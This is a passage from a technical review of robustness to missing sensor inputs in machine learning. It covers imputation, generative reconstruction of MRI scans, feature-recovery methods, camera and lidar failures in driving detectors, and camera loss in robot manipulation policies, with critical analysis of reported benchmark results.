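A designer who can retrain the model doesn't strictly need a good substitute. Josse and colleagues also prove, for one input that may be missing, that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible learner, filling in any constant during both training and use leads to the best possible predictor. A more elaborate substitute can even make learning harder. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) shows that after expected values are filled in, the best predictor has sudden jumps unless it is $f^*$ itself. A filled-in value looks like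 an ordinary reading, so the model would have to treat that exact value differently from its neighbours. With an availability flag, it can use two separate smooth rules.

### Generating raw data

The most literal way to reconstruct a missing input is to generate the picture, scan or sound itself. Wu and colleagues list many examples, including networks that generate missing colour and depth images for robots that recognize objects. Copying data from a similar sample is simpler, but some versions choose a sample from the same class, which is impossible once the model is deployed because the model has to predict the class.

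The training objective strongly affects what such a generator does when it is unsure. Let a be an image from the working sensor, b the matching image from the missing one, and f the generator. Two common objectives are

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(a)-b\rVert_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log D(f(a))\big].$$

The first objective is to minimize the pixel-by-pixel difference between the generated image and the real one. The second comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which another network learns to estimate the probability that an image is real, and the generator learns to raise that probability for the images it produces.

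Suppose one type of brain scan leaves a 30% chance that another type would show a tumour. A model trained to minimise the absolute error of each pixel leaves the tumour out, because the median pixel value is the tumour-free one. A model trained on squared error produces a faint patch at 30% of the tumour's full brightness. A generator that perfectly matches the distribution of real scans produces a complete tumour in about three of every ten images. Its images look the most realistic, but a single image doesn't show how uncertain the tumour's presence or absence is.

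In practice, the results can be worse. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to turn one type of MRI scan (FLAIR) into another (T1). They used 1,700 image slices, half with tumours, and varied the share of T1 training images that showed tumours from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. For each share, they trained a CycleGAN (which learns from unpaired images), a conditional GAN (which needs pairs) and a network with the pixel-by-pixel objective.

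CycleGAN removed tumours when its T1 training images were all healthy and added them when all those images had tumours. Its output had to resemble the target images, including the share with tumours, whatever the patient's own scan showed. Diagnoses based on the conditional GAN's scans varied less, though the scans' pixel errors still changed with the share of training images with tumours. The pixel-by-pixel network was the least affected, failing mainly when its training images had no tumours but the scans it had to translate did.

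Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature. The scans came from a synthetic dataset, the shares were deliberately extreme, and the classifier that judged the output was only 80% accurate. The experiment shows that such errors can happen, but not how common they are. Cohen and colleagues advise against interpreting translated images directly without tools to verify them, but don't object to using them as extra training data. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests adding a training loss on marked regions such as tumours, so that the generator has to preserve them.

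The tumours that disappeared were visible in the original FLAIR scans. The data-processing inequality only sets an upper limit on the information a reconstruction can retain from its input, and a reconstruction can also destroy evidence. A doctor or model should therefore always receive the original input alongside the reconstruction.

### Recovering features

A task model doesn't need every pixel, so many methods estimate the features that an encoder would have computed from the missing input. An early example is *SMIL* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2021), which studied datasets in which most training samples are incomplete. A full generator is hard to train on so few complete samples. According to *Modality Influence in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023), SMIL instead learns a set of priors from complete samples and estimates only how to weight them.

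SMIL uses Bayesian meta-learning. The model takes a learning step on incomplete samples, and training minimizes its loss on complete samples after that step. SMIL did better than autoencoders and GANs on three datasets. In a later experiment with pictures and recordings of digits, only 5% of the training samples had sound, and the models were tested on pictures alone. *Multi-modal Learning with Missing Modality via Shared-Specific Feature Modelling* (2023), which introduced ShaSpec, reports 93.33% accuracy for ShaSpec and 92.89% for the best of four older methods, which included SMIL.

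IMDer, from Wang, Li and Cui (2023), in *Incomplete Multimodality-Diffused Emotion Recognition*, generates features by diffusion. During training, it adds random noise z to the features of the missing input, and a network s learns to predict that noise from the noisy features $x_t$, the features c of the available inputs and the noise level t. The losses are

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 0.1\,(L_{\text{score}} + L_{\text{rec}}), \qquad L_{\text{score}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \sqrt{\lambda(t)}\; s(x_t, c, t) + z \big\rVert^2.$$

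λ(t) is a weight that depends on the noise level. In use, IMDer starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. A decoder then refines the result, and $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared difference between the refined features and the true ones.

The table shows how often IMDer and GCNet, the best earlier method in the comparison, correctly distinguished positive from negative opinions in the CMU-MOSI videos.

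| Available inputs | GCNet | IMDer |
|---|---|---|
| Text, voice and face | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Text | 83.7 | 84.8 |
| Voice and face | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Face | 56.1 | 61.3 |

IMDer lost 22 points without text, even though it generated text features from the voice and face. It lost less than one point when it had only text, because voice and face added little. Reconstruction helped more when inputs were missing at random. At the highest missing rate, where clips had on average about one of the three inputs, IMDer reached 71.9% and GCNet 65.7%.

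Averaged over all missing rates, IMDer scored 79.6%, compared with 77.8% without the decoder and 74.5% with neither diffusion nor the decoder. The two-sensor example suggests why the decoder helps. The decoder receives only the random draw, and training with squared-error loss makes it shrink the draw towards the average. In the example, this multiplies the draw by 0.44 and lowers the error from 0.47 to 0.39.

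However, the comparison with the stripped-down version isn't entirely fair. According to the paper's formulas, both recovery losses use the true features of inputs that count as missing, so the full system trains on data the stripped-down version never uses. Rheude and colleagues hid these inputs throughout training in their comparison and found that IMDer had no general advantage over a simple masked transformer.

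Later work has extended the approach. *RoHyDR* (Jin, 2025) adds adversarial training and recovers the fused features as well as those of each input. *GSDNet* (2025) reports better results than IMDer on the same two emotion datasets, but notes that most recovery-based models get much worse when many inputs are missing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated denoising steps may make IMDer too slow for real-time use, which would be another obstacle for robots.

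### Projecting tokens

A small network can also predict a transformer's missing tokens in a single pass. Nezakati, Reza and colleagues, in *MMP*, do this directly after the layers that turn raw inputs into tokens. Masked Modality Projection works as follows:

1. In each training step, hide each modality with a probability of 0.5.
2. Let eight learned summary tokens per available modality collect information through cross-attention.
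3. Combine these with the summary tokens of the hidden modality, and use the result to attend to the original tokens of the available inputs.
4. Pass the output through a small network to get the projected tokens, and feed these to the hidden modality's branch of the model.

The training objective adds an alignment loss to the task loss. The alignment loss measures the difference between projected and real tokens, squaring small differences but not large ones.

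Nezakati and colleagues tested several versions on NYUDv2, where the model must label every pixel of an indoor scene. The score, in percent, is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes.

| Training | Colour and depth | Colour only | Depth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete inputs only | 56.30 | 51.05 | 6.01 |
| Modality dropout | 51.12 | 48.80 | 29.79 |
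| Dropout and a linear projection | 51.31 | 51.08 | 35.48 |
| The same with the alignment loss | 52.84 | 50.73 | 40.60 |
| Full method, with cross-attention | 53.81 | 52.04 | 41.08 |

With depth alone, the full method beat modality dropout by 11.3 points. Half of this gain came from the linear projection without any loss training the projected tokens to resemble real ones, so the colour branch can evidently use tokens computed from depth even without that training. Adding the alignment loss gained another five points. The full method loses 2.5 points when both sensors work. Without the score of a depth-only specialist, we can't tell how much of the remaining drop in performance is avoidable.

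Reza, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens*, reconstruct even less. In their two-input model, each encoder summarizes its input in one class token $c_i$. They add a proxy token $p_i$ to each encoder, which attends to that encoder's own input but learns to predict the other encoder's class token:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 0.2\,\big(\lVert p_1 - c_2\rVert^2 + \lVert p_2 - c_1\rVert^2\big).$$

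If the second input is missing, $p_1$ replaces $c_2$. The model then adds the two tokens and applies a linear classifier. This suits the proxy well because a squared-error loss trains the proxy to predict the expected token, which the linear classifier maps to the expected score for each class. Only the final conversion of scores into probabilities is nonlinear. Masked Modality Projection inserts its tokens much earlier, so they still have to pass through almost the whole network.

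On MM-IMDb, the film-genre dataset, the proxy tokens scored 11.55 F1 points higher than modality dropout when all the images were missing. On Food-101, the model recognized 75.66% of dishes from photos alone, compared with 73.12% without the alignment loss. That gain is uncertain because accuracy changed irregularly with the weight of the loss. At weights of 0.1 and 0.3, accuracy was 73.48% and 73.72%, hardly better than without the loss.

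Reza and colleagues also compared individual predictions on Food-101 with and without the proxy when the text was missing. The proxy corrected about 15% of all predictions and made about 3% wrong. On MM-IMDb, it slightly lowered the scores for short films and documentaries, probably because a poster contains too little information about these categories.

Comparable robustness may be possible without reconstructing anything. *SimMLM* (Li, Chen and Han, 2025) gives each modality its own expert and learns a gate that weights the experts according to which inputs are available. A ranking loss discourages the model from doing worse when it gets more inputs. In the reported experiments, it did better than competing methods on brain-tumour scans, Food-101 and a dataset of digits.

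### Reconstructions that hide a fault

A reconstruction can also interfere with fault detection. The alarm in the two-sensor example goes off when the readings differ by more than 1.96. If the software replaces the second reading with its expected value, the variance of the difference drops from 1 to 0.17, so the sensors appear to agree unusually well. If the software uses a random plausible draw instead, the variance stays at exactly 1, and no test on the two readings can reveal that one of them is invented.

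The danger grows if the remaining sensor develops a fault. If all its readings shift by 3, comparing them with a real second sensor's readings raises the alarm 85% of the time. If the missing reading is replaced by its expected value, which is computed from the faulty reading, that value shifts by 2 in the same direction and the alarm goes off only 1% of the time. The fault monitor should therefore ignore reconstructed inputs, and their availability flag should stay at 0.

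Treating the substitute as real also makes the system overconfident. It would report an error of 0.20, as if both sensors were working, when the actual error is 0.33. Josse and colleagues note that filling in a single value in statistics likewise leads analysts to underestimate uncertainty. Drawing many substitutes instead of one corrects this. In the example, the resulting estimates have a variance of 0.13, which added to 0.20 gives the actual error.

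A robot can use the estimated error to decide when to stop relying on a reconstruction. Suppose it may act only while that error is below 0.30. After losing the second sensor, it could continue while the last reading is recent enough to keep the error at 0.24, but it would have to stop or ask for help before the error reached 0.31.

Such a rule works only if the generator estimates its own uncertainty well. A generator trained only on healthy T1 scans could produce a hundred draws that all omit a patient's tumour, and their close agreement would suggest that the result is reliable. A robot can test its generator while the wrist camera still works by predicting the camera's pictures and recording how far off the predictions are. But if the camera fails mainly in glare, tests made mostly in ordinary light will underestimate the generator's errors.

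## Camera and lidar failures in automated driving

Many automated driving systems use cameras and lidar to locate the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around them. A camera records colour and brightness across its whole field of view, which helps to tell a cyclist from a signpost, but a single image gives only indirect clues to distance. Lidar measures distance directly, day or night, but its points are sparse and have no colour.

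Most of the tests below use nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded by cars with six cameras and one lidar. The main task is to draw a three-dimensional box around each object and name its class.

### Two sensors on one map

Many detectors combine camera and lidar data on a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of the ground seen from above in which each cell holds a list of features. Lidar points have three-dimensional positions, so each point maps directly to a cell. A camera pixel, however, could show something at any distance along a ray. A common method, Lift-Splat-Shoot, estimates how likely each distance is and spreads the pixel's features along the ray in those proportions. The detector then joins the camera and lidar features in each cell and uses them to detect objects.

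An error in depth moves an object on the map. If a camera overestimates distance by 10%, a car 40 metres away is placed at 44 metres. The nuScenes rules accept a detection if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre, using limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A correctly recognized car in the wrong place can therefore count as both a miss and a false alarm.

Average precision measures how completely a detector finds the objects of one class and how few false alarms it raises. The mean over ten classes and the four distance limits is the mAP. The nuScenes detection score, or NDS, combines the mAP with five errors $E_k$, in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as "parked":

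$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[\,5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,E_k)\big)\Big].$$

The errors cover only the objects the detector found, so a detector that finds very few objects but describes them accurately can still get a decent NDS.

### Losing lidar and losing cameras

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) tested three fusion models with all lidar points removed and the cameras intact. All three scored 0 on both measures, as did CenterPoint, a detector that uses only lidar.

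In the same benchmark, the cameras did little to make up for partial lidar loss. When lidar points came only from a 120-degree sector, a third of the full circle, the fusion model TransFusion kept 30% of its mAP with all six cameras working, while the lidar-only CenterPoint kept 27%. In another test, each object had a 50% chance of losing its lidar points, as can happen with a black car in the rain. TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 34.6, although every object was still visible in the camera images.

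Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, likewise found that no fusion model worked without lidar points. To get a measurable result, they kept only the points from a 90-degree sector in front of the car. The mAP fell by 89% for BEVFusion and by 95% for TransFusion. These widely quoted figures describe a partial loss, so they understate the effect of a complete lidar failure. With all camera images black and the lidar working, the mAP of the same models fell by only 9% and 11%, respectively.

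Xie and colleagues also report BEVFusion models trained on one sensor, which allows us to split the losses in mAP as before:

| Fault | Both sensors | Specialist | Fusion model with the fault | Lost information | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar reduced to a front sector | 68.5 | 35.6 | 7.9 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Cameras black | 68.5 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

The camera specialist had no lidar, while the fusion model still had a quarter of the lidar's field of view. The true reliance on lidar is therefore greater than 27.7 points.

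The damage looks much smaller in NDS, which combines mAP with how accurately a model estimates properties such as the size and velocity of the objects it detects. TransFusion's mAP fell to 3.4, but its NDS fell only by half, from 68.9 to 34.7. Nearly all of the remaining score came from its estimates for the few objects it found.

How much a camera or lidar failure hurts depends on the model and the task. MVX-Net, another fusion model in the 2022 benchmark, fell from 61.0 to 17.5 mAP when all its cameras except the front one failed. TransFusion fell only from 66.9 to 64.4, because it had gained little from its cameras. Cameras matter more than lidar for mapping lanes, crossings and pavements. *MetaBEV* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the overlap between BEVFusion's maps and the true ones fell from 62.7% to 36.7% without lidar and to 4.1% without cameras.

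### Why the camera features disappear too

Even a perfectly trained system would show some asymmetry between losing its lidar and losing its camera. Suppose the two sensors in the two-sensor calculation are a lidar with a noise variance of 0.1 and a camera with a noise variance of 2. The best weights are then 0.87 for the lidar and 0.04 for the camera, and the error is 0.09. Replacing the camera's reading with zero barely changes the error. Replacing the lidar's reading with zero raises it to 0.92, although an estimator designed for the camera alone would reach 0.67. Most of the increase comes from losing the lidar's information, and the remaining 0.25 is avoidable.

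This doesn't explain a score of zero, since camera specialists find many objects. In many designs, the camera features can enter the calculation only with the lidar's help:

- MVX-Net and PointAugmenting project each lidar point into the picture and attach the image features found there. Without points, there is nothing to attach the features to.
- TransFusion proposes candidate objects from lidar features and then refines them with the pictures. *CrossRay3D* (2025) blames this two-stage design for its failure without lidar.
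- Some map-based detectors use lidar to estimate the depth of each pixel. If the lidar fails, they can no longer place the image features correctly.

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, isolated the effect of this last dependence. Their detector, Grace-BEV, has two ways to place camera features on the map, one guided by lidar and one that estimates depth from the pictures alone. They removed all lidar points and forced the trained detector to use one path at a time. The lidar-guided path gave 0.0 mAP and the independent path 31.6. The cameras, the other weights and the test scenes were the same, so the method of placing the features made the difference. (The detector had learned to use the two paths together, which may have made each of them weaker on its own.)

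### Designs that accept either sensor

MetaBEV starts with a learned feature list, or query, for each cell of a 180 × 180 map. The query for a cell at position p collects information from the camera map, the lidar map or both, roughly as

$$\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{available maps}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} A^{x}_{k}\,W\,x\big(p+\Delta p^{x}_{k}\big).$$

For each available map x, a small network predicts the offsets Δp of K nearby positions and their weights A. W is a learned matrix. A missing sensor drops out of the sum, so the design needs no placeholder. Four such layers combine the sensors, and two more let the cells exchange information.

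Despite its flexible fusion, MetaBEV scored only 2.9 mAP without lidar after ordinary training on both sensors. Ge and colleagues then continued the training with cameras alone, lidar alone or both, each a third of the time, a form of modality dropout. Without lidar, mAP rose to 39.0 and NDS rose from 9.8 to 42.6. The mAP with both sensors also improved slightly, from 67.4 to 68.0. In map drawing, however, the same training lowered the score with both sensors from 70.4 to 68.5.

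Ge and colleagues point out that MetaBEV without lidar beats a camera-only BEVFusion by 1.4 NDS points. MetaBEV's own camera-only version is a stricter comparison. It reached 49.4 mAP, 10.4 points above the switched model without lidar. When the cameras failed, the switched model was just 0.6 points below MetaBEV's lidar-only version. So even after balanced training, the model made much better use of lidar alone than of cameras alone.

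Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, combined 15% modality dropout with a gate that weights the sensors separately in each map cell. The weights depend on factors including the density of lidar points, the uncertainty of the camera's depth estimates and the distance from the car. The developers report that the system keeps 79.7% of its NDS and 67.3% of its mAP without lidar, and 87.9% and 85.2% without cameras.

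Multiplying the full scores by these shares gives about 50 mAP without lidar and 64 without cameras. The first figure would be well above MetaBEV's 39.0, but there are reasons for caution. *MambaFusion* includes no camera-only specialist for comparison and no version trained without dropout, so we can't tell how much dropout contributed. The system scored 46.0 with only part of the lidar's field of view missing, which is less than the 50 implied for no lidar. This may have happened because dropout prepared it to lose the lidar completely but not partially.

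The paper's tables also conflict. The errors listed for the full system in the main ablation could give an NDS of at most 71.3 by the formula above, but the paper reports 77.9. Another table lists much smaller errors that are consistent with 77.9.

### Grace-BEV and its rivals

Zhang and colleagues retrained the baselines themselves and compared many detectors on the same faults. Grace-BEV is added to existing detectors, here to one of two systems named BEVFusion. A small router uses the lidar features to set the weight of each camera path. A second gate then adjusts the combined camera and lidar features cell by cell.

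The first stage of training uses only the cameras, so that the independent path works before lidar can dominate. The second stage trains only the router and the gate, and the third trains the whole network. In the second and third stages, a quarter of the samples lack lidar and another quarter lack camera images. The table gives mAP.

| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | 120° of lidar | Half the objects without lidar points | No cameras |
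|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 34.3 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion with modality dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 22.5 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 41.1 | 59.9 | 63.6 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 61.0 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 49.9 | 67.1 | 62.1 |

Without lidar, Grace-BEV matches the 32.6 scored by the camera-only detector from its first training stage, so by that comparison it has no unimodal gap left. But MEFormer, an existing transformer-based system, does better in every column except the last. Grace-BEV's advantage is that it is smaller, with 42 million parameters to MEFormer's 87 million. A larger version of Grace-BEV, built on the other BEVFusion, scored 34.7 without lidar and 65.7 without cameras.

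The poor result for ordinary modality dropout contrasts with MetaBEV's. Training may be unable to fully repair a camera path that depends on lidar for depth, or the dropout baseline may have had too little training. When Zhang and colleagues left out the camera-only stage, Grace-BEV scored 23.4 with both sensors working, compared with 56.3 for CenterPoint on lidar alone. A detector that scores this low with working sensors is probably undertrained, so these comparisons may reflect the short training schedule more than the effect of dropout.

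The explanation of the router also leaves one result unexplained. If the lidar delivers no points, the router gets the same input in every scene and should always choose the same mixture. Zhang and colleagues report an average weight of about 0.49 for the lidar-guided path in this case. Yet the router reached 32.8 mAP, while fixing the weight at 0.5 gave only 24.1. A change of about 0.01 in the weight should not make a difference of 8.7 mAP.

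A simpler safeguard is to keep a complete detector for each sensor. *SARFusion* (2026) has separate prediction branches for cameras, lidar and both together, and learns to route between them according to the scene. The 2022 benchmark had already set the standard that a fusion model that loses one sensor should do no worse than a model built for the other sensor alone.

### Faults in both sensors

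Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, tested six object detectors and four map-drawing models on 16 simulated corruptions, each at three levels of severity:

| Affected sensors | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Cameras | two, four or five views lost; random frames lost |
| Lidar | 8, 16 or 20 beams lost; crosstalk from other sensors; incomplete echoes |
| Both, from one cause | fog; snow; motion blur; misalignment in space; misalignment in time |
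| Both, from separate faults | each of the two camera faults with each of the three lidar faults |

Object detection suffered most when lidar beams were lost, either alone or together with lost camera views or lost camera frames. Lost views, lost frames and incomplete lidar echoes each did little harm on their own, but incomplete echoes combined with either camera fault reduced performance substantially. We would expect this pattern when sensors provide redundant information, and it means that testing one sensor failure at a time can miss a serious weakness.

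IS-Fusion had the highest NDS on clean data, 74.0, but CMT was more robust. Averaged over the corruptions, CMT kept 67% of its clean NDS of 72.9, while IS-Fusion kept 62% and BEVFusion kept 55%. CMT's original training included modality dropout, which may have helped, but CMT also used larger images and a different image encoder. These percentages are based on NDS, so they may understate how many objects the detectors missed.

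Snow harmed map drawing the most. It hides road markings and weakens the lidar's reflections, and the four models' scores fell from 62–74 mAP to 19–24. Scores also fell sharply when camera data was lost and the lidar either lost beams or had crosstalk.

In Zhang and colleagues' weather tests, adding cameras sometimes made detection worse. At the second-highest level of snow, CenterPoint scored 11.9 with lidar alone, while with both sensors BEVFusion scored 7.0 and Grace-BEV 12.1. At the highest level, every detector scored below 3, and an algorithm for choosing the better sensor is of little use when neither provides enough information. Both studies simulated the weather on recordings made without it, so the levels may not match real snowfall.

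Sensors can also disagree because one has moved. In *MambaFusion*, Narayanan and colleagues rotated the cameras by one degree and shifted them by ten centimetres without giving the system their new positions. NDS fell by 5.3 points in a version without a correction step and by 3.2 points in one that learns to realign the camera and lidar features.

### From missed objects to driving

All of these scores come from recordings, in which a missed object has no consequences. The mAP counts objects on every side of the car, including many that don't affect its next move. A detector can therefore keep most of its mAP and still miss a pedestrian who steps into the road, and a car with lidar only in front can have a very low mAP even though it detects the vehicle it is following.

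Closed-loop simulation measures how well the car drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes Bench2Drive, a test with 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Its driving score takes the percentage of each route that the car completes, multiplies it by a penalty factor for each infraction, and averages the results over all routes. The penalty factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light.

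*WZPlanner* (2026) used this kind of score to evaluate driving through roadworks. It repeated 76 scenarios on a clear day, at foggy dusk and on a stormy night, giving 228 routes for each system. On the routes with valid results for all four systems, one that combines cameras and lidar had the highest driving score, but SimLingo, which uses only cameras, had the highest success rate. This test shows how complete systems cope with bad weather, but measuring the effect of a sensor failure would require switching off a sensor on the same routes and comparing each system's results with and without it.

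A car that responds safely to a sensor failure could get the same driving score as one that responds dangerously. Suppose the lidar fails halfway along a route. One car pulls over and scores 50 because it has completed half the route. Another finishes the route but hits a pedestrian, and also scores 50 because the collision halves its score.

Driving slowly can also lower the score. Under one version of the rules, each slow-driving infraction multiplies the score by 0.70, while the version that most recent papers use reports speed separately. Hydra-NeXt, a driving model, scored 65.89 under the first version and 73.86 under the second. A system that responds to a lost sensor by driving more cautiously could therefore score lower than one that does not detect the loss.

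## Robots that lose a camera while acting

A robot arm that misjudges the position of a cup moves to the wrong place and takes its next pictures from there. In a closed loop like this, one wrong prediction changes every later input, and a broken sensor stays broken as the robot keeps acting.

For example, suppose a robot uses the two-sensor estimator and its gripper is 10 cm from a cup. Both sensors measure that distance without noise, and at each step the robot moves the gripper by its estimate, $0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2$. The table gives the remaining distance in centimetres, which is negative if the gripper has gone past the cup.

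| State of the second sensor | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Replaced with zero | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Frozen at 10 cm | 2.0 | −2.8 | −5.7 | −10 |

If the failed sensor reads zero, the robot moves more slowly but still reaches the cup, because the working sensor keeps measuring the remaining distance. If the sensor freezes, the first step is the same as with two working sensors. The old reading then keeps driving the gripper forward until it settles 10 cm beyond the cup, where the two readings cancel out. If both sensors froze, the robot would move 8 cm at every step until it hit something or reached its joint limits.

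A learned policy may also be unable to recover from an error. People who demonstrate a task usually move straight to the cup, so few recordings show what to do from 10 cm beyond it. Small risks add up over a task. If a policy makes 100 decisions and each has a 0.5% chance of an error it cannot correct, it succeeds 61% of the time. If a fault raises that chance to 2%, it succeeds 13% of the time.

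Unfamiliar situations can cause failures even when every sensor works. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes simulated tabletop tasks in seven ways. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, succeeded in 93.3% of the tests with new backgrounds and 88.7% of those with new lighting. It succeeded in only 56.4% when the camera had moved and 31.9% when the robot started from a different position.

Some newer models handle new starting positions well, but moved cameras remain difficult. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% for new starting positions and 60.9% for moved cameras. A model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) reached 60.8% with new starting positions and 65.7% with moved cameras, compared with 96.8% on the standard tasks. The changes aren't equally severe, so these percentages don't show which type of change matters most.

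### Cutting cameras partway through a task

Jiang and colleagues built MAIL-Bench to measure what happens when a camera stops in the middle of a task. It has 18 tasks in simulated kitchens, such as opening a drawer or turning on a tap, with 50 fixed scenes for each, or 900 in total. The robot has a wrist camera and two third-person cameras on its base. A test has four steps:

1. Run the policy with all cameras working. Exclude the scenes it fails, and record its completion time T in each of the others.
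2. Restart each solved scene from the same state and with the same random seed.
3. After 30%, 45% or 60% of T, cut the wrist camera, both third-person cameras or all three for the rest of the attempt.
4. Count how many of the solved scenes the policy still solves.

Because the cut depends on T, slow and fast policies lose their cameras at about the same stage of a task. With all cameras working, π0.5 solved 362 scenes and GR00T N1.5, an open VLA from NVIDIA, solved 405. The next table shows percentage retention, averaged over the tasks, for cuts at 30%, 45% and 60% of T.

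| Cameras lost | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 16.5 / 21.9 / 30.7 | 16.5 / 26.7 / 37.7 |
| Both third-person | 34.0 / 36.5 / 47.6 | 24.7 / 28.5 / 40.7 |
| All three | 3.8 / 8.6 / 17.6 | 4.8 / 8.9 / 12.4 |

Losing the single wrist camera reduced performance more on average than losing both third-person cameras. Robots retained more of their performance when the loss came later in the task, at least partly because less of the task remained.

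Which camera matters more depends on the task. When π0.5 lost the wrist camera at 30% of T, it failed in all 30 scenes in which it had previously turned on a tap. When it lost both third-person cameras instead, it succeeded in all 30. The third-person cameras mattered more for closing a fridge, where π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 23 scenes without the wrist camera but in only 2 of 23 without the third-person cameras.

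### Training and prediction in MINT

MINT, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, continues a policy's training with incomplete views and then generates substitutes for missing views during use.

The training is a form of modality dropout over time. All cameras work in 60% of the training episodes, the wrist camera fails in 17%, the third-person cameras fail in 17%, and everything fails in 6%. In most of the faulty episodes, the loss begins 30% to 70% of the way through and lasts to the end. The rest have short interruptions. An attention mask excludes the missing images.

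During use, MINT generates substitute images in one of two ways, depending on which camera fails. If the wrist camera or all cameras fail, it measures how the image moved between the last two frames and continues that motion. If only the third-person cameras fail, it uses a world model, which predicts future images from earlier ones and the robot's commands.

The world model also predicts the wrist camera's picture, which MINT compares with the real one, since that is still available. If the two differ too much, the predicted third-person views are probably wrong too, and MINT stops using them. It also stops using them if the predicted pictures change too much or too little, if they look too unfamiliar, or after 64 control steps (3.2 seconds). The policy then works without the missing views for the rest of the attempt.

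The checks on the extrapolated pictures are looser. They begin only after 64 steps. For the first 3.2 seconds, the policy therefore acts on motion extrapolated from two frames, and nothing stops it if the extrapolation is wrong.

### Where MINT's gains come from

For GR00T N1.5, Jiang and colleagues tested two intermediate versions. One used MINT's predictions and got the same amount of extra training, but only with complete views. The other got the missing-view training but no predictions. The overall score averages full-camera success and the nine retention rates. All values are percentages.

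| Version | All cameras working | Wrist lost at 30% | Third-person lost at 30% | All lost at 30% | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0 | 16.5 | 24.7 | 4.8 | 24.6 |
| Complete-view training and prediction | 53.2 | 29.4 | 31.6 | 7.9 | 35.1 |
| Missing-view training only | 54.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 | 15.1 | 43.8 |
| MINT | 54.4 | 45.7 | 50.4 | 14.7 | 46.2 |

With all cameras working, MINT raised success from 45.0% to 54.4%. Equal extra training on complete views raised it to 53.2%, so training with missing views can explain only 1.2 of the 9.4 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that missing views may have helped by reducing the model's dependence on superficial cues from particular cameras. Their results show that the policy can learn to work without a camera and perform no worse when all cameras are working.

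Missing-view training matters much more once a camera fails. When the policies with and without this training both used predictions, the training raised the overall score from 35.1 to 46.2. Adding predictions to a policy that already had this training raised the score by only 2.4 points, mainly in cases where the third-person cameras were lost early. Each world-model prediction takes about 40 times as much computation as one GR00T decision.

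The cause of the first gain, from 24.6 to 35.1, is less clear because no version had extra training on complete views without prediction, and the original model also ran with a different interval between decisions.

MINT helped π0.5 less, especially without the wrist camera. With MINT, retention went from 16.5% to 15.6% when the camera was cut at 30% of T, from 21.9% to 27.4% at 45%, and from 30.7% to 41.7% at 60%. Only the change at 60% was clearly larger than chance.

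These comparisons also use different scenes, because each policy is tested with camera cuts only in scenes it has already solved. π0.5 solved 362 scenes in its original form and 417 with MINT. The original solved no scenes in three tasks, which count as zero in its averages, while MINT solved five scenes across them. In one of these tasks, MINT solved only one scene, and solving it again after the wrist camera failed at 60% of T accounts for 5.6 of the 11 points gained.

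Over the 15 tasks that π0.5 solved at least once both with and without MINT, adding MINT changed retention without the wrist camera from 20% to 15% for the earliest cut and from 37% to 43% for the latest, and left it at 26% for the middle one. Pooling all scenes instead of averaging over tasks still gives a gain of about 11 points for the latest cut. So MINT probably helps π0.5 when the wrist camera fails late, but there is no sign that it helps when the camera fails early. Comparing the two versions only on scenes that both had solved would be a fairer test.

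Jiang and colleagues also ran MINT with GR00T N1.5 on a real AgiBot G2 robot in four tabletop tasks. They report that it succeeded more often than the original model under each type of camera loss, and no less often with all cameras working. They ran ten trials of each task under each condition.

### Black and frozen pictures

In MAIL-Bench, the software flags the missing picture. Suh and colleagues studied cameras that fail without such a warning, leaving a black or frozen picture. They trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with and without proprioception and tested them in LIBERO, the simulated tasks that *LIBERO-Plus* builds on. The table shows success rates in percent over 450 attempts per condition, with one camera faulty from the start.

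| Policy | Both cameras working | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with proprioception | 93.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| π0.5 without | 94.4 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GR00T with proprioception | 98.7 | 51.6 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| GR00T without | 97.1 | 34.4 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

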